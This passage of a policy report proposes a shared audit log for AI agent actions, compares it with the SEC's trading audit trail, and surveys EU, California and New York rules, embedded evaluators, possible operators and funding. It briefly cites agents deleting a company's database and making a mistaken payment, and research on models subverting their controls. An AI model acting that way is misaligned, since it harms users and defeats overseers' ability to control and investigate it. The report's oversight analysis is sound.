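| Fingerprints in a public log | The steps, and that Fir changed one | About four weeks | No | Almost nothing from the log itself |
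| Preservation after an incident | Only what the companies still have | Weeks | Yes, before the notice arrives | Evidence from that incident |
| Full recording of high-stakes actions | Which model erred | About four weeks | Yes, unless it also uses fingerprints | One company's most sensitive tasks |

The best arrangement probably combines the last four. Companies would keep metadata in a common format for a year or more, send fingerprints to a log every few minutes, and save the full text for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. A preservation notice would cover anything else that turned out to matter. Most ordinary chats would leave no lasting copy of the text.

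The main advantage of a central database is that regulators can look for problems nobody has reported. The SEC needs this because it may receive no complaint when a trader spreads fake orders across several exchanges. Something similar could happen with AI if a criminal split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and sent each to a different provider. Metadata alone would rarely reveal the plan, though, because the calls would look like millions of others.

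A central database would also help when the victim does not know which company to ask. Hugging Face had a log of the intruder's actions but not the provider's name or a task ID. Under the combined arrangement, Hugging Face's investigators would have had to ask each large provider to search for the stolen logins or the times of the attack. That is much easier than sending requests to 1,768 brokers, because a few companies run most of the leading commercial models.

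## Who could require, run and pay for an AI record

OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to combine their records of the July break-in. Reporting to the CAT is mandatory, and five conditions support it: a law that gives the regulator access to firms' records, licensed firms that cannot trade without reporting, industry bodies that can act jointly, one main regulator, and transactions that can carry a fee. The last is the only condition that AI clearly meets.

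### What the SEC could rely on

Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC decide which records exchanges and brokers must keep and hand over. No US agency has a comparable power over AI companies' logs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may come closest, because it can order companies to file reports about their business. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots for a one-time study. If the FTC tried to use the same power to create a permanent record of model calls, it would face the CAT critics' objection that Congress never approved anything so large.

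AI companies also don't need a license. The closest thing to a license requirement will be New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

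The statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A broker that refused to report to the CAT could lose its business, but a company that does not file this statement risks a fine of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes. The fine comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

Lawmakers could use existing gatekeepers, such as the payment companies that most US states license. A law could forbid these companies to accept an agent's payment without a task ID. That rule would cover the invented $4,800 payment but not the deletion of PocketOS's database, because cloud hosts don't need such a license.

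The law let the SEC order the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT together. AI companies have trade groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, but none has a legal duty to police its members. A law creating a body with that duty would need careful wording. According to the legal publisher CCH, a ruling reserved votes on the exchanges' joint plans for SROs, partly because the statute names only them. An AI law that named only model providers might likewise exclude deployers and the companies that agents attack.

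The SEC oversees every firm that reports to the CAT, but AI has no equivalent regulator. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) describes state policy as fragmented and federal policy as politically contested. The FTC, a banking regulator and a state attorney general could all take an interest in a mistaken payment by an AI agent, but none of them supervises every company involved.

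The fee is the easy part, because providers already count tokens to bill their business customers.

### What companies must record now

Investigators can join two companies' records only if the records share what the SEC calls "key fields", such as a routed order ID. None of the main AI rules requires such a field.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Start date | Could investigators join two companies' records? |
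|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only by chance |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A report on a serious incident, usually within 15 days | In practice, probably the same dates | No |
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable models, if they sign | An account of a serious incident, first due within 2 to 15 days | August 2025 | Not directly, but the account may name other companies |
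| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four facts about a critical incident, within 15 days | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same four facts, within 72 hours | January 2027 | No, unless the state asks for more |
| US federal standards work | Nobody is obliged to follow it | Voluntary standards for agents | In progress | Possibly, if companies adopt a common ID |

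The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the customer in the invented payment case, who noticed the mistake after ten weeks. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* points out that the minimum also gives companies a legal reason to keep logs containing personal data, which EU privacy law otherwise bars them from keeping longer than necessary.

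But the law gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended and who checked the result. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with one company's software, which calls another company's model. The employer and the software company would both have to keep logs, but one might file an applicant under a name and the other might file the same applicant under a session number. The model's provider might not have to log the call.

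These rules usually wouldn't cover coding agents or bill-paying agents, because the high-risk category is mainly for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and for AI in certain regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, delayed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay partly to unfinished standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

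One provision of Article 73 would help investigators. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The duty covers only that provider's system, so it does not preserve evidence at the other companies involved.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for the most useful reports. Signatories describe the chain of events, name the model involved, look for the root cause and keep the related documents for at least five years. Investigators might learn from a good report which deployer to ask next. But a provider can describe only what it saw, and the code does not provide a shared number to link its records to those of other companies.

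California and New York ask for much less. California's SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York asks for the same four items. Neither state's list includes the model's version, the deployer or any logs. The states differ most on how quickly companies must report incidents, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

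Most incidents would not have to be reported to either state. Apart from certain kinds of deception, a critical incident must involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists this high threshold among that law's limitations. PocketOS's lost database would not count as a critical incident. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and that deception had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

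The public will not see the reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that even California's legislators and governor may receive copies without details that companies call trade secrets. Both states plan annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, but these will omit the names an outside researcher would need to match one company's account to another's.

New York has more room to improve because its new AI office can add reporting requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident. The office could ask a provider for task IDs and the names of the other companies involved. It would have more difficulty compelling those companies to answer, because the RAISE Act imposes its duties on frontier developers.

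The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has also asked how organizations should identify agents, control their permissions and log their actions. A widely used agent ID would supply one of the missing fields. NIST can't force private companies to adopt it, but other agencies could require it in the AI products they buy.

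### Outsiders inside one company

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside researchers work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

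METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and the limits of this access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster. A shared record would face the same objection, which is another reason to leave prompts and responses with the company that made them.

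OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary.

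A company that voluntarily gives outsiders access can also withdraw it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A legal duty would be harder to abandon, but New York dropped third-party audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

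Even unlimited access to one company would not replace a shared record. An assessor at OpenAI in July might have seen the alert about its agents, but not the 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's log. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, but it was assessing the risk that those agents would act against their developers' wishes, not following a task from one company to another.

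### Could the companies simply agree?

AI companies could set up a record without a law, but competitors that make agreements risk breaking antitrust law. Agreeing on a common log format is much safer legally than agreeing to slow AI development, which could leave customers with worse products. Companies that share a log format can all keep competing.

US courts generally weigh the benefits of a joint standard against any harm to competition. A 2004 law reduces the damages that some standards bodies can face, though it does not protect the companies that take part.

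Companies could still misuse the process. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). AI companies could similarly choose log fields that their own software already produces and that smaller competitors would struggle to supply. The data is also a risk, because Google might compete less aggressively on price if it could see how many calls OpenAI's customers made each day.

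Exchanges face less antitrust risk because the SEC supervises their joint work. For this reason, the Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) that antitrust law did not apply even to commission rates that exchanges had fixed. AI companies have no such supervisor, but they would face less risk if a law specified what each company must report and kept the reports from its competitors.

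### Five possible operators

If companies kept their own records and sent only fingerprints to a public log, the operator would have a much smaller job than FINRA CAT does. It would run the log and pass investigators' requests to the right companies.

A **government agency** could run the record and punish companies that failed to report. Voters would know whom to blame if it went wrong. But people have good reason to fear a government record of what they ask AI, even one that starts with only fingerprints, because a later law could expand it. An American agency might also struggle to get reports from foreign companies, and European regulators might not want to depend on it.

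An **industry consortium** would know the technology best and could start soonest. The exchanges did eventually build a working system, but it took them 12 years, and they were regulators with legal duties of their own. AI companies would have no comparable duty, would be deciding what evidence to keep about themselves, and would risk an antitrust suit.

Nobody can join the records without a common format, so a **standards body** has to be involved. Groups such as the W3C already bring competitors together to write formats that anyone can use, but they are poorly placed to do more because they do not inspect companies or fine them for leaving fields blank. A law that depends on a standards body's work can also stall, as the EU's high-risk rules did.

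An **independent nonprofit** could serve several regulators without belonging to any of them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children is a precedent. US law requires competing online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover to this private nonprofit, which passes the reports to the police. Unlike METR, the center does not need each company's permission. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the center counted as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment, so using a nonprofit would not remove the constitutional questions. A nonprofit would also need funding, and would be tempted to treat its funders leniently.

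**Insurers** have a financial interest in good evidence because they want to know who caused a loss before they pay for it. They could refuse to cover a company that kept poor logs. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods. But insurers have no power over a company that buys no insurance, and they can exclude AI from their policies instead of requiring good logs. They would also have a conflict of interest in running the record, because it would be used to decide whether they have to pay.

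The nonprofit seems the best choice, mainly because AI has no single regulator. It would still need a law requiring companies to report, an agency to enforce that law, and a standards body to maintain the format.

### Who should pay

If a central database of metadata cost the estimated $19 million a year, a fee on each call would be tiny:

$19 million ÷ 4.6 trillion calls ≈ $0.000004 per call

That is about $4 per million calls. A log of fingerprints should cost less, though the companies would have to pay to store the records.

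A fee per call makes heavy users pay more, which roughly matches the cost they create. It also gives deployers a reason to put a whole task into one long call instead of 20 short ones, which would leave investigators fewer steps to examine. The saving would be negligible at first. If a model costs $1 per million tokens, an average call of 5,400 tokens costs about half a cent, or 1,300 times the fee. The bigger problem is that the fee misses companies running open-weight models on their own computers, which have no provider to collect it, and is not tied to harm, since an agent may delete a database with a single call.

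A levy on revenue avoids these incentives, because a company pays the same however many calls it records. If three providers earned $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion from AI, they would pay $11.4 million, $5.7 million and $1.9 million of a $19 million bill. The RAISE Act already charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the state's costs, though it does not define them. Someone would have to decide how much of Google's advertising revenue comes from AI. A cutoff like New York's $500 million would also let a company just below it pay nothing. With only a few companies paying, each would notice waste but also have a reason to call useful fields wasteful.

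If the government funded the record, the agency that chose the data fields would have to find the money to collect them. Companies would have no financial reason to change how they use AI or how they report revenue. But taxpayers would pay for a risk that AI companies create, and Congress could cut the funding in any year. The SEC can recover its budget through fees on securities sales, but no similar fee exists for AI.

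The levy looks best for a program this small, as long as a public body approves the budget. Otherwise the companies that pay could underfund the operator, or the operator could spend their money without a check. None of the three methods covers companies' own spending on preparing and storing records, which could easily exceed the operator's costs. Whoever adds a field to the record should therefore have to publish an estimate of what companies will spend on it.
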